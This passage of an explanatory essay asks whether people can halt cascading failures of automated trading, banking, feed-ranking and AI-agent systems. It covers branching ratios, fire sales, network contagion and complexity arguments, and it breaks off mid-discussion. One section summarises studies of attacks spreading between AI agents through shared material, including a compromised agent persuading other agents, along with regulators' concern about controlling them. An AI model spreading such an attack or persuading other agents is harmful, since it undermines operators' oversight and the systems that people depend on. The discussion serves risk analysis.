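# Can People Stop a Cascading Failure of AI Systems in Finance and Social Media?

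## The systems in use and what it means to stop them

A cascade is a chain of failures in which each one makes the next more likely. Blackouts can spread this way when an overloaded power line trips and its load shifts to neighbouring lines, which then trip too. Something similar can happen among automated systems in finance and on social media, because each system changes the data that the others read. A trading program that sells shares pushes the price down, and the lower price may trigger another firm's program to sell. On a social network, a post that many people share rises in the ranking, so more people see it and some of them share it again.

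These loops run faster than anyone can follow on a screen, so people may already have lost the ability to step in once several systems fail together. But there is a fair amount of experience with blunt controls, such as temporarily closing a market, that don't require understanding the software. Judging whether people can still step in requires knowing which systems are running, how much freedom their owners give them, and what counts as stopping one in time.

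### Trading programs, bank models and feeds

In algorithmic trading, a program decides the timing, price or size of orders with little or no human action. Much of it is routine. A pension fund selling a million shares gives the order to an execution program, which splits it into small orders and spreads them over the day to move the price as little as possible. Market-making programs quote a price to buy and a slightly higher price to sell, and update both many times a second. Other programs trade on patterns. For instance, when the prices of two related shares drift apart, a program may bet that the gap will close. People choose the strategy and set limits in advance, but nobody reviews individual orders before they go out.

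Banks use models for less visible decisions. A credit model estimates how likely an applicant is to miss repayments, and the bank lends if the estimate falls below a cut-off. A fraud model scores each card payment as the customer pays, and blocks those that look unusual. Payment software checks, routes and releases transfers, and forecasts how much cash the bank will need that day to cover them. Errors in these systems are more likely to deny loans to solvent people, or stop a great many cards from working on the same day, than to cause a dramatic movement on a chart.

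A recommendation system is software that selects and ranks what each user of a platform sees. It gathers candidate posts or videos and predicts how likely the user is to click on each one, watch it to the end, comment on it or share it. It then combines these predictions into a score for each candidate and sorts the candidates by score. The system records how the user responds and uses that data in later predictions.

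Any of these systems can run on fixed rules or a trained model, and engineers fix the two in different ways. A fixed rule is an instruction that a person wrote, such as "sell if the price falls 5% below what we paid". If the rule is bad, an engineer can read it and change it. To build a trained model, developers start with past examples, such as loan histories, and a training procedure adjusts a very large number of internal values until the model's outputs fit the examples. The model has no written rule for an engineer to correct, so developers have to retrain it, put back an older version or limit it with fixed rules.

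An AI agent is a system that carries out sequences of actions by itself, such as placing orders or posting messages. Most current agents consist of a large language model (the kind of model behind chatbots) with access to tools. A person gives the agent a goal, and the agent chooses the steps towards it. Whoever stops an agent also has to withdraw its permissions and find out what it has already done.

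### How far firms have deployed them

The older technologies are widely used. Algorithmic trading is routine on the large stock, futures and currency markets. Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and YouTube all show a ranked feed as standard, so nearly everyone who opens one of them is using a trained model. Cambridge Judge Business School's *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026) found that 58% of firms were at least piloting AI for fraud detection and 54% for credit risk modelling. Back-office process automation was more common, at 79%.

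Trading firms mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk operational tasks such as research, Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, said in a June speech, *Agents of change* (Breeden, 2026). She based this on a practitioners' review from an industry body, the Financial Markets Standards Board, and added that the position could change quickly. In April, she had written to Parliament's Treasury Committee that firms had not yet adopted generative or agentic AI in a way that would present systemic risk, but that she expected the risks to grow, potentially fast (Breeden, 2026, *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*).

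At the end of the year, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which looks for risks to the UK financial system as a whole, still considered the use of agents in systemically important functions to be limited, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026). The committee is more concerned about the technology itself. In the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on 26 November, it writes that recent incidents have further illustrated how hard it is to align and control both single agents and groups of interacting agents.

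Numbers come from the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), a survey that the Bank ran with the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms' conduct. The two regulators had answers from 196 firms, of which 105 completed the long version with questions about agents. Of those 105, 80% have deployed agents, as DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports. That sounds like a great deal until one looks at what the agents may do. A firm can appear in more than one row:

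| What the agents may do | Share of the 105 firms |
|---|---|
| Support a decision that a person makes | 80% |
| Carry out actions within predefined rules | 46% |
| Act alone, except that certain actions need human approval | 22% |
| Start and carry out actions with little human involvement at the time | 2% |

In a Bank of England survey, only two of 105 firms (2%) gave AI agents a high degree of autonomy. At most 9% use agents to execute trades, start payments or approve outcomes for customers, or plan to within a year. The Financial Times reported on 13 November that JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI decide trades by itself, according to 凤凰网's *英国央行调查：80%金融机构已用AI智能体，仅2%赋予高自主权* (2026).

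So Breeden's description still held after the autumn, at least for Britain, but with some caveats. The firms reported on themselves, and the results describe only those that took part, as Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) notes. A count of firms is also a poor guide to the market because firms differ in size. The top ten respondents hold 62% of the AI systems that firms rated as highly material, according to Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026). If one big trading house handed its orders to agents, the 2% figure would change by a single point, but the effect on the market could be much larger.

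Surveys elsewhere found fewer firms using agents, though one reported far more autonomy. According to HK01's *代理型AI席捲金融業！*, Hong Kong's securities regulator surveyed 20 large financial institutions and their 78 locally licensed affiliates in July and August. It found that 30% were using agentic AI and another 25% were piloting it, with uses that included some trading-related activities. The non-profit Cloud Security Alliance, cited by CIO Dive, found that 62% of financial firms have deployed agents and that 93% of those firms give them autonomy. The gap between that 93% and the British 2% is probably due to different definitions, since an agent that acts within predefined rules has some autonomy.

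Firms are moving from systems that recommend actions to systems that take them, though how far they have moved is less clear. The FCA's *The Mills Review* argued in July that this shifts the risk from harm inside one firm towards harm across the system. In shopping, Breeden said, consumers have so far mainly used agents for recommendations and made the payments themselves, but technology companies, merchants and payment systems are working on automating payment.

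The reassuring figures cover only agents, and present-day markets are still fast and not closely supervised. The programs that already trade without a person checking each order run mostly on fixed rules and trained models, so a firm that sends thousands of orders a second can truthfully report that it has no autonomous agents. For now, the danger of a trading cascade lies mainly in this older automation.

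### What would count as stopping a cascade

The claim that people have lost control has a strong form and a weak form. The strong form is that no one could stop a cascade, either because nobody has a control that would end it or because every such control would fail. The weak form is that people could stop it, but only after serious harm. These need different evidence. If someone once ended a runaway failure by unplugging a system, but did so an hour too late to prevent serious harm, that counts against the strong form but not the weak one. It is easy to mistake such cases for evidence that no one can stop a cascade.

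"Stop" can mean three things. Halting a system prevents it from taking further actions. Correcting it removes the cause of the failure, so that the system behaves properly when it runs again. Reversing a failure undoes its effects. A bank might halt a faulty fraud model in minutes by going back to simpler rules, but need weeks to correct it. The bank might never make up for the loss to a customer whose house purchase fell through because a payment did not arrive. Similarly, a platform can delete a false rumour, but not undo the fact that a million people have read it. Halting comes first because it limits the damage left to repair, although it does not repair any damage already done.

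### The steps of control

Control over a running system breaks down into five steps: observe, decide, act, confirm and restart.

A person or an automatic monitor has to notice that something is wrong, but only around half of the firms in the long British survey reported ongoing monitoring, according to DIGIT. Firms also see less of a model when a supplier runs it. Legal 500 reports that outside suppliers provide 53% of the systems that firms rate as highly material, and that 81% of respondents rely on the vendor's assurances and contract terms for these systems.

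Next, a person with authority has to decide whether the odd behaviour is a fault or just an unusual day, and whether stopping would do more harm than carrying on. The FCA expects firms to have escalation triggers, according to The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026). These are conditions, set in advance, under which a problem is referred to someone with the authority to decide.

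A more demanding arrangement is the human in the loop, where a person must approve, or can veto, an automated action. Breeden thinks this is unlikely to be realistic for everything agents do. HK01 reports that Hong Kong's regulator similarly doesn't require a person to approve every action, but asks for controls in proportion to a system's permissions and possible impact. If they are right, people will make most of their decisions about fast systems either in advance, by setting limits, or afterwards, by stopping them.

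To stop a system, staff cancel its orders, cut its connection or use a kill switch, which cancels its pending actions and prevents new ones. People outside the firm may also be able to stop it. *Could financial infrastructure be used to govern AI agents?* (2025), a post on the Bank of England's staff blog, Bank Underground, suggests that withdrawing an agent's access to networks such as Visa or SWIFT could serve the same purpose, because an agent that cannot pay for anything cannot do much.

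People in a hurry skip confirming that the system has stopped. Someone has to check that no order remains in the market and that no second copy of the program is still running. If a second copy is running, the damage continues while everyone believes it is over.

Most of these services have to be restarted because society needs them. A bank cannot leave its payments off for a week, so it needs a fallback, a simpler or separate way to keep the service running while the main system is off. The FCA expects firms to maintain fallbacks, but only a minority of the surveyed firms had tested their plans for leaving a supplier, Lewis Silkin reports. Breeden has raised larger possibilities for recovering from a cyber attack, including entirely separate back-up systems for key firms and arrangements for one institution to take over another's basic functions, as in a programme Ukraine launched in 2022.

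### The time-to-halt test

Time to halt is the time to notice a failure, decide what to do and make the stop take effect, added together. A stop succeeds if

time to notice + time to decide + time to take effect < time until serious or irreversible damage.

In these terms, the strong form of the claim is that no stop ever takes effect, and the weak form is that the stop takes effect too late. The test needs a threshold set beforehand. Without one, anyone can call any stop a success, because the failure could always have gone on longer.

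In a hypothetical case, a trading program malfunctions and loses 10 million dollars a minute. Staff need 3 minutes to notice, 5 to decide what to do and 2 to disconnect it. The time to halt is 10 minutes and the loss is 100 million dollars, half of which is lost while staff discuss a problem they have already noticed.

Whether this stop succeeded depends on the firm's capital, the cushion that absorbs losses. If the threshold is insolvency, a firm with 150 million dollars of capital has 15 minutes and survives. A firm with 60 million has six minutes and becomes insolvent during the discussion. Its off switch works when staff reach it four minutes later, but by then it is too late to prevent the insolvency.

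The right-hand side of the inequality can also change. According to Business Quarter, the Financial Policy Committee is concerned that widespread use of agents could speed up the movement of deposits and investments and leave firms and regulators less time to respond, even if every agent does what its owner intended. A control that is fast enough today could then fail the test. A control can also fail when the damage is slow. A credit model that wrongly rejects applicants may do its damage over many months, which leaves ample time to decide and act, but only if somebody notices the problem.

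The invented case is also easier to handle than a cascade, because only one program fails and disconnecting it ends the failure. In a cascade, its selling might have set off other firms' programs by the fourth minute. The failure would then last until people who may never have spoken to one another had stopped enough of the programs for the selling to die out. The loss per minute is also constant in the invented case, whereas in a cascade it can climb while the staff are still deciding. How fast it climbs depends on the branching ratio, the average number of further events that one event directly sets off.

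## How one failure sets off the next

### Counting a cascade

Suppose that one program's selling sets off n other bouts of selling on average. Each of these sets off n more, which adds n² in the next generation, then n³, and so on. Counting the first event, the average total is

1 + n + n² + n³ + … = 1/(1 − n),

provided that n, the branching ratio, is below 1. (Call the sum S. Multiplying it by n gives the same series without the opening 1, so nS = S − 1, and the formula follows.) At n = 0.5 one event leads to 2 events in all, at 0.9 to 10, and at 0.99 to 100. Small changes in n therefore matter far more when n is already close to 1.

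Cascade sizes vary widely around the average. If the number of direct follow-ups to each event follows a Poisson distribution with mean n, then at n = 0.9 about 41% of events set off nothing, while a small number start cascades of more than a hundred events. Even a dozen disturbances that died out are therefore poor evidence that the next one will.

When n is exactly 1, every cascade dies out, but the average size is infinite. When n is above 1, a cascade can grow until it runs out of things to affect, although some still die out early by chance, including about one in five when n = 2.

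### The cost of stopping late

Epidemiologists use R for the same quantity, the average number of people one infected person infects. If R is above 1 and a control blocks a share b of all transmissions, the average drops to R(1 − b), which is below 1 whenever b is more than 1 − 1/R. For R = 2 the control has to block more than half of the transmissions, for R = 3 more than two thirds, and for R = 10 more than nine tenths. So a control can end a cascade without blocking every transmission or relying on knowledge of how the systems work.

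A control that only just passes the threshold ends the growth, but many more events can still follow. Suppose R is 2 and 1,000 events have just happened when the control starts. If it blocks 60% of transmissions, the ratio is 0.8, and each of those events still leads to 4 more on average, or 4,000 in total. If it blocks 90%, the ratio is 0.2 and only about 250 more follow.

Delay does much more damage than leakiness. A cascade that doubles every minute grows 1,024-fold in ten minutes. The firm in the earlier example took ten minutes to halt its malfunctioning trading program, and spent five of them on discussion. If the failure had been doubling every minute, settling in advance when to disconnect would have cut its growth from 1,024-fold to 32-fold.

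How long people have to stop a cascade depends on both R and how long each event takes to set off the next. With R = 2, ten doublings take ten minutes if each generation takes a minute, but only ten seconds if each takes a second, in which case the cascade may be over before anyone notices it.

### How close markets run to the threshold

Traders don't label their orders with the event that prompted them, so researchers have to infer n from timing. Their usual tool is the Hawkes process, which the statistician Alan Hawkes introduced in 1971 and which seismologists use to model aftershocks. Each event temporarily makes further events more likely. The expected number of events per second at time t is

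λ(t) = μ + Σ φ(t − tᵢ).

Here μ is the background rate of events that come from outside, such as reactions to news, and the tᵢ are the times of past events. The kernel φ describes how much a past event adds to the rate and how that effect fades. The total area under φ is n. For instance, if each price change immediately adds 0.8 events per second and this effect fades exponentially with a time constant of one second, n is 0.8. The average cluster then contains five price changes, one from outside and four set off by the market's own activity. So n is also the share of events that earlier events triggered.

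Filimonov and Sornette (2012), in *Quantifying reflexivity in financial markets*, fitted this model to futures on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. They used windows of 10 to 30 minutes and counted every change in the mid-price, the point halfway between the best offer to buy and the best offer to sell. Their estimate of n rose from around 0.3 in the late 1990s to between 0.7 and 0.8 from 2007, and they linked the rise to algorithmic trading. They tested whether they were just measuring a busier market by keeping the number of price changes per day but scattering them at random times, and the results allowed them to reject that explanation.

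Hardiman, Bercot and Bouchaud (2013), a team at the investment firm Capital Fund Management, studied the same contract in *Critical reflexivity in financial markets* and found no rise. They estimated that n stayed close to 1 from 1998 to 2011. They fitted two-month periods and used a kernel that fades slowly, so that a price change can still have some influence days later. They also tested whether the 2012 paper's method could have produced the rise by itself. They generated artificial data in which n was always exactly 1 but reactions became faster over the years, then analysed it in 30-minute windows with a quickly fading kernel. The estimated n was below 1 and climbed steadily, much as in the 2012 paper. On this account, feedback was strong throughout the period, and more of it now happens within half an hour.

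Filimonov and Sornette (2013) replied with their own artificial data in *Apparent criticality and calibration issues in the Hawkes self-excited point process model*. The events were independent, so the true n was 0, but the background rate switched between busy and quiet spells. The fitted n was close to 1. If the model has a fixed background rate and the market is busy for some outside reason, the model can only fit the extra events as feedback.

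This objection also bears on a simpler estimate in Hardiman and Bouchaud (2014), *Branching ratio approximation for the self-exciting Hawkes process*, which needs only the number of events in each of many equal time windows:

n ≈ 1 − √(mean/variance).

When events are independent and occur at a constant rate, the variance of their count equals the mean, so n = 0. If the windows hold 100 events on average and the variance is 10,000, n is 0.9. For the S&P contract, the estimate approaches 1 as the windows get longer, but a changing flow of news would also raise the variance. Hardiman and Bouchaud say that n = 1 follows only if the Hawkes model describes markets exactly, and they consider it very plausible that real markets are more complicated.

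Later studies mostly count against n = 1. Wheatley, Wehrli and Sornette (2019), in *The endo–exo problem in high frequency financial price fluctuations and rejecting criticality*, let the background rate vary and strongly rejected n = 1. Wehrli, Wheatley and Sornette (2021), in *Scale-, time- and asset-dependence of Hawkes process estimates*, found that holding the background rate constant makes little difference in windows of up to two hours, but can add as much as 0.3 to n in windows that span days. Sornette is an author of both papers, so they are not independent evidence. *Packets, Transactions and Queues* (2026), a study of Chicago Mercantile Exchange data, similarly treats a fitted value of n = 1 as a sign of a modelling or numerical problem.

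More data may not settle the matter. Herrera-Marín (2026), in *Minimax and adaptive inference for branching ratios under long memory*, proves that very slow feedback leaves nearly the same trace in a finite record as events from outside. For the kind of slow kernel in his simulations, halving the worst-case error takes a record roughly 13 times as long, compared with 4 times in ordinary statistical problems. He adds that this near-equivalence pushes flexible estimates down while a shifting background pushes estimates up, so the two errors may partly cancel. Very fast feedback is also hard to measure. Lee (2026), in *Event definition and the branching ratio*, points out that a Hawkes model can explain two events a millisecond apart only by the earlier one exciting the later one. Exchanges sometimes bundle messages under a single timestamp, so some of this apparent feedback comes from record-keeping.

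Estimates for other markets are also high. *Stochastic Modelling of High-frequency (HF) Crypto Limit Order Book (LOB)* (2026) estimates 0.75 for Bitcoin. *Cross-product Modelling in Continuous Intraday Electricity Markets via Hawkes Processes* (2026) finds about 0.95 for electricity traded on the day of delivery, and the figure is almost the same in stressed and normal conditions.

In the big markets, n is probably below 1, though nobody knows by how much. An error of 0.3 can be the difference between an average cluster of about three events (n = 0.7) and one with no limit (n = 1), so n is a poor gauge of how bad the next crash could be. The events are also tiny. The S&P contract's mid-price changed around 350 times every ten minutes in 2010, and nearly all of those changes were harmless. Filimonov and Sornette saw their estimate jump to 0.95 in the Flash Crash of May 2010 and suggested that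 such jumps might give early warning, but one crash is weak evidence for that.

The two camps disagree less about speed, which matters more to anyone trying to stop a cascade. Hardiman and colleagues found that the shortest reaction time in the market had fallen exponentially, roughly in step with the rise in computer speed. They concluded that bursts of trading were as inevitable in 1998 as in 2011 but now unfold much faster. If so, automation has cut the time people have to step in, whether or not it has made markets more prone to cascades.

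### A fire sale, round by round

A fire sale is forced selling that lowers prices and so forces others to sell. Debt often forces these sales. For example, a fund might have assets of 100 and debt of 90. Its own capital is then 10, so its leverage (assets divided by capital) is 10, and its lenders require it to keep that ratio.

The price of the fund's assets now falls by 1%. The assets are worth 99, the debt is still 90 and the capital is 9, so its leverage is 11. With capital of 9, the fund may hold only 90 in assets, so it has to sell 9, nine times what it lost, and repay debt with the proceeds.

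Suppose that after an initial 1% fall, selling 9 pushes the price down by another 0.4%. That fall makes the fund sell again. If each fall is 0.4 times the one before, the total fall is 1 + 0.4 + 0.16 + … = 1/(1 − 0.4), or about 1.7%. This is the same sum as in the branching calculation, with percentage falls in place of events.

If a second, identical fund also sells in every round, the factor doubles to 0.8 and the total fall is 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5%, three times as deep as with one fund. Either fund could have tested its own position carefully and still expected a fall of only 1.7% if it assumed that it would be selling alone.

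With a third fund the factor is 1.2 and the sum has no limit, which can't be right. One reason is that the funds shrink. After the opening round each holds 90 instead of 100, so the next 1% fall forces a smaller sale. Redoing the calculation with shrinking holdings gives the last column:

| Number of funds | Factor per round at the start | Total fall, simple sum | Total fall, with shrinking holdings |
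|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 1.7% | 1.6% |
| 2 | 0.8 | 5% | 3.3% |
| 3 | 1.2 | No limit | 7.6% |

So the fire sale among three funds does burn out, but only after each has lost more than half of its capital.

The simple sum can also understate the risk, because it treats a given sale as always moving the price by the same amount. In a calm market, bargain hunters may buy and soften the fall, but in a panic they may hold back. If the same sale moves the price twice as far, the factor is 0.8 for one fund and 1.6 for two. The sum also leaves out bankruptcy. A 10% fall before the fund can sell wipes out its capital, and its lenders may then sell everything they can seize.

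How much the funds borrow makes a large difference. If each fund had started with debt of 80 instead of 90, a 1% fall would have made it sell 4 instead of 9. Even with three such funds, the factor would be about 0.53 and the simple sum about 2.1%.

### Thresholds and networks

In a branching process, each event has a separate chance of setting off others. Sometimes, though, a member of a network can survive the failure of one neighbour but not two. Duncan Watts modelled this in *A simple model of global cascades on random networks* (2002). Each member has a threshold, and it fails (or adopts a fashion, or joins a riot) once the share of its neighbours that have done so reaches that threshold.

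If members of a network fail once 18% of their neighbours have failed, a member with five neighbours fails when one of them does (20%), while a member with ten fails only when two do. Adding links therefore gives a failure more routes to spread but reduces its effect on each neighbour. When links are very sparse, a failure cannot spread far, and when they are very dense, nearly every member can withstand a single failed neighbour. Large cascades happen between these extremes. Near the dense end of that range they are rare, but those that start reach almost the whole network.

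Prasanna Gai and Sujit Kapadia applied this idea to banks in *Contagion in financial networks* (2010). The links are loans, and a bank's capital sets its threshold. Suppose a bank has capital of 4 and has lent 20 in equal parts to other banks. With four borrowers, one default costs it 5 and it fails. With ten borrowers, one default costs it 2 and it survives, though three defaults would make it fail. Gai and Kapadia found that more links can make contagion less likely but more widespread when it occurs.

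The size of the initial shock also matters. *Systemic Risk and Stability in Financial Networks* (Daron Acemoglu, Asuman Ozdaglar and Alireza Tahbaz-Salehi, 2015) shows that dense links between banks can contain a small shock but spread a large one. In a simplified example, ten banks each have capital of 4, and one fails with losses that fall equally on the banks linked to it. If all ten are linked, losses of 27 take 3 from each of the other nine, and they survive. Losses of 45 take 5 from each, and all ten fail. If the banks are instead split into two separate groups of five, losses of 27 take almost 7 from each of the four neighbours, so the whole group fails. Losses of 45 also bring down only that group, because the other group has no link to it.

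These models apply fixed rules, but real lenders may pull their money out before anyone defaults, which speeds up a cascade, and governments may rescue a bank, which slows it down. The models still give a reason to distrust a good record. A densely linked system may have absorbed every small shock for years because of the same links that would spread a large one.

### Posts and AI agents

Online sharing fits the branching model well. If a platform shows each share of a post to 200 people and one in 250 of them shares it again, the ratio is 0.8 and the post fades. If the ranking system then shows each share to 300 people, the ratio is 1.2 and the post spreads. The platform can bring the ratio back below 1 by preventing just over a sixth of the reshares. A modest change to a ranking rule could do that without anyone judging whether the post is true.

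The fit has limits. People rarely share the same post twice, so the ratio falls as the audience runs out. Some behaviour follows thresholds instead. For example, a person might repeat a joke after seeing it once but withdraw savings only after several friends have. Estimates from famous cases also mislead. Filimonov and Sornette note that earlier Hawkes studies of book sales and YouTube views had selected blockbusters, which biases the results towards n = 1. A feed can also show a post to a million people without anyone sharing it, so a limit on resharing would come too late for most of the audience.

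AI agents can also pass on faults when one agent's output becomes another's input. The ratio is then roughly the number of agents that read a message multiplied by the chance that the message corrupts each of them. With ten readers, the ratio exceeds 1 if that chance is above 10%. Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, calculate from published attack rates that one compromised agent could start an outbreak through a channel with ten readers, even if every reader ran the frontier model that best resisted such attacks in one benchmark.

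*Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) reports experiments with an attack that spreads through material that agents share. As uninfected agents ran out, each infected agent was infecting fewer than one other on average, and total infections grew roughly in a straight line instead of exponentially. The spread was also very uneven. In one run with the model Kimi-K2.6, 20 of the 23 infected agents traced back to a single starting agent. This is fairly good news for control. Forecasts that assume steady doubling overstate such an outbreak after its early phase, and cutting off a few widely read agents could achieve more than blocking the same number at random, provided staff know in advance which agents those are.

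A value of R measured in the laboratory may not hold elsewhere. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) uses an epidemic model with the same threshold. Below 1, the expected cascade is finite, and above 1, a very large one becomes possible. But repeated contacts, limited capacity, shared causes of failure and policy checks between agents shift the threshold. Operators therefore have to estimate R for each deployment and can't infer it from a benchmark of how often one agent misbehaves.

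A shared cause can make many agents fail without any of them affecting another. If 100 agents each have a 1% chance of failing on a given day and fail independently, about one fails per day, and the chance that all fail together is practically zero. If all 100 run on the same model and fail only when it does, the average is still one per day, but on about one day in a hundred they all fail at once. Adding more agents that run on the same model doesn't prevent this, and neither does blocking messages between them.

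Two Federal Reserve economists, Nagaraj and Lee (2026), develop a theory of this problem in a preliminary paper, *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, using purely illustrative numbers. They find that dividing a fleet of agents into separate segments can limit contagion, but that the risk from a shared model remains however large the fleet is. In their theory, a compromised agent can also persuade other agents instead of infecting them technically, so cutting technical links alone does not contain the outbreak.

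Nagaraj and Lee also argue that no amount of monitoring or intervention while the agents are running can substitute for preventing irreversible harm beforehand. If that were true of every cascade, it would support the strong form of the claim that people have lost control. But they assume that controls applied at that stage cannot affect how often the irreversible action happens, and their conclusion follows almost directly from that assumption. The assumption fits a payment that has already left the bank better than an order that an exchange can still cancel.

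## When a system is too complex to control

Complexity is a more common reason than irreversible harm to doubt that people can still step in. The argument is that automated markets and feeds have so many interacting parts that nobody controls them any more. But "too complex" can mean that nobody can explain what the parts do, that nobody can predict what the whole system will do, or that nobody can steer or stop it. Only the last is a loss of control, although people often cite the first two as evidence of one.

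### Unexplained, unpredictable or unstoppable

A double pendulum is one rod hanging from the end of another. A physics student can write down its equations, but if someone swings it hard, a tiny error in measuring its starting position soon ruins any forecast. Anyone can still stop it by grabbing it. Doctors used general anaesthetics for more than a century with little idea of how they act on the brain, and the explanation is still incomplete. Yet anaesthetists can predict the effect well enough to adjust the dose during an operation and wake the patient afterwards. Meteorologists understand the physics of a hurricane and can forecast its path days ahead, but nobody can stop it.

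People may therefore be able to stop a system that they can't explain or predict. Explanations matter more for correcting a system than for stopping it. Without an explanation, engineers may spend months looking for a fault, as Facebook's engineers did when its ranking system had one. Predictions help people choose when to stop a system and anticipate what else stopping it will disrupt. Steering a system is also harder than stopping it. For example, few people who can stop a double pendulum by grabbing it could make it follow a chosen path.

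### Perrow's argument

The American sociologist Charles Perrow made the classic argument from complexity in *Normal Accidents* (1984). He starts from the premise that no design can prevent every failure, whether a stuck valve, a gap in a procedure or an operator's mistake. He then argues that in some systems, small failures combine in ways that no designer foresaw and no operator can make sense of at the time. On an assembly line, a jam holds up the next station and everybody can see why. In a reactor, one part may cool, feed and send readings to several others, so two unrelated faults can combine to confuse the operators.

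Some systems are also tightly coupled, meaning their steps follow one another quickly, in a fixed order and with little slack. Trouble then spreads before anyone understands it. Perrow concludes that a system with both properties will sooner or later have a serious accident, however well people run it. He calls even rare accidents of this kind "normal" because they follow from the nature of the system. Safety devices may not help, since each one is another part that can fail or mislead.

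His main example is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Pumps that fed water to the steam generators stopped, and closed valves blocked the backup supply. Pressure rose in the reactor, and a relief valve opened to release it but then stuck open. Operators thought the valve had closed because a light on the control panel had gone out, but that meant only that the controls had sent the signal to close. They also misread other instruments, concluded that there was too much water, and cut back the emergency cooling. About half of the core melted.

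A system can remain dangerous after it has been shut down. The automatic shutdown ended the nuclear chain reaction within seconds, but the fuel kept giving off heat, and cooling water escaped for more than two hours until a newly arrived supervisor had a second valve closed.

Perrow also thought that authority should be spread out when failures combine in surprising ways, because people on the spot need the freedom to investigate and improvise. But when trouble spreads in seconds, everyone has to carry out a rehearsed response without discussion, so authority should be central. He thought no organisation could do both well, and he recommended abandoning nuclear power and nuclear weapons.

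Fast markets seem to fit this theory well. One large difference is that an exchange can create slack by closing, while reactor fuel keeps producing heat whatever the operators want. Perrow did not count the 2008 financial crisis as a normal accident, and in *The Meltdown Was Not an Accident* (2010) he blamed deliberate choices by people in finance. He argued that some accidents are bound to happen, but not that people can't cut them short. His argument supports, at most, the weak form of the claim, that people stop a cascade only after serious harm.

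### The reply from aircraft carriers

Researchers at Berkeley looked for organisations that, by Perrow's reasoning, should have had many accidents but had very few. They studied air traffic control, a nuclear power plant and US Navy aircraft carriers. In *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (1987), Gene Rochlin, Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts describe how carrier crews get round Perrow's dilemma. In routine work, the crews follow rank and procedure. When operations speed up, whoever knows the job best makes the decisions, regardless of rank, and even the most junior sailor on deck can suspend flight operations if they see a hazard. The crews also train constantly and check one another's work.

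Scott Sagan tested both theories on the American nuclear arsenal in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). No American weapon had ever detonated accidentally, but he found many near misses. During the Cuban missile crisis, a guard at a base in Minnesota shot at an intruder, probably a bear, that was climbing the fence. He set off a sabotage alarm that was linked to other bases. At one of them, in Wisconsin, faulty wiring set off the signal to launch nuclear-armed interceptors instead. An officer stopped the aircraft by driving onto the runway with his lights flashing.

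Sagan took such cases as support for Perrow, and the interaction between a bear and a wiring fault is hard to foresee. But a person with a very crude control still ended a failure that nobody at the base understood. Both theories are hard to refute, because Perrow can treat a clean record as luck and his critics can treat a near miss as a successful recovery.

The carriers are a poor model for a whole market because a carrier's crew shares one commander and one goal, while trading firms are rivals and can't see one another's programs. As in the fire sale, each firm could be careful and the market could still fail. The carriers' rule that a junior sailor can call a stop would be much easier to copy.

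### How much variety a controller needs

Another argument holds that only something as complex as a system can control it. People usually base it on the law of requisite variety, which the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby set out in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956). "Variety" is the number of different states something can be in. Suppose that for any given response, different disturbances always lead to different outcomes. Then

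number of outcomes ≥ number of disturbances ÷ number of responses.

A controller with 3 responses to 12 disturbances can, at best, reduce the number of different outcomes to 4. It needs 12 responses to hold the system to a single outcome.

The opening condition matters a great deal. The law doesn't require a controller to match everything that goes on inside a system, only the differences that would otherwise show up in the outcome. An off switch removes those differences. In this invented example, a trading program can go wrong in three ways:

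| Fault | Reload the data | Restore the old version | Disconnect the program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupted price data | Trades normally | Still faulty | Stopped |
| Bad software update | Still faulty | Trades normally | Stopped |
| Stolen password | Still faulty | Still faulty | Stopped |

Staff need a different response for each fault to keep the program trading, and they don't yet have one for the stolen password. They can stop the program with a single response, as long as they know that something is wrong. The law therefore limits their ability to steer the program much more than their ability to stop it. It applies again when they want to restart the program, but by then they have more time to find the right response.

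In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System* (1970), Ashby and Roger Conant later proved that the simplest of the best possible regulators always gives the same response to the same state of the system. This result is weaker than the title, which seems to require a deep understanding of the system. A rule that halts trading whenever the price has fallen by a set amount also responds this way, but it contains no theory of why prices fall.

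### What nobody can compute quickly

Computer scientists have a precise version of the claim that nobody can predict a system. They call a problem tractable if the time needed to solve it grows no faster than some fixed power of its size, such as its square or cube. Most believe that NP-hard problems have no method this fast that works on every case. Researchers have proved hardness results for several financial problems, but each result is narrower than the claim that finance is too complex to control.

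*Computational Complexity and Information Asymmetry in Financial Products* (Arora, Barak and colleagues, 2011) examines whether buyers can detect rigged collateralised debt obligations (CDOs), which are investments that pool many loans. In the paper's simplified version, a CDO pays out unless too many of its loans default.

Suppose a bank has 1,000 classes of loan and knows that 100 are worthless. Each of the other loans has a 50% chance of default. The bank builds CDOs from 100 loans, each from a different class, and a CDO pays out unless more than 65 of its loans default. If the bank mixes its loans at random, a typical CDO has ten worthless loans and about a 1% chance of failing. If the bank instead puts 30 worthless loans into some of the CDOs, those CDOs have about a 45% chance of failing.

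Buyers can see which classes are in which CDO, but not which classes are worthless. They can't feasibly check every set of 100 classes for one that turns up suspiciously often in some group of CDOs, because the number of such sets has 140 digits. Finding the rigged CDOs amounts to finding an unusually dense patch in a random network, and Arora and colleagues rely on a conjecture that no fast method can do this. In some versions of the model, buyers can't prove the rigging even after they have lost their money. Some designs prevent tampering, at least in the simple setting.

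*Sensitivity and Computational Complexity in Financial Networks* (Hemenway and Khanna, 2015) showed that a regulator who knows everything about who owns what can still find it hard to work out how many institutions a shock could bring down. In the paper's model, institutions own assets and shares in one another. If an institution's value drops below a threshold, it loses a further lump of value, which may push others below their thresholds. When the regulator knows which assets will fall and by how much, counting the failures is easy. When the regulator knows only the size of the total fall, they have to find the worst way to distribute it across the assets. There are about 17 trillion ways for a shock to hit ten assets out of 100.

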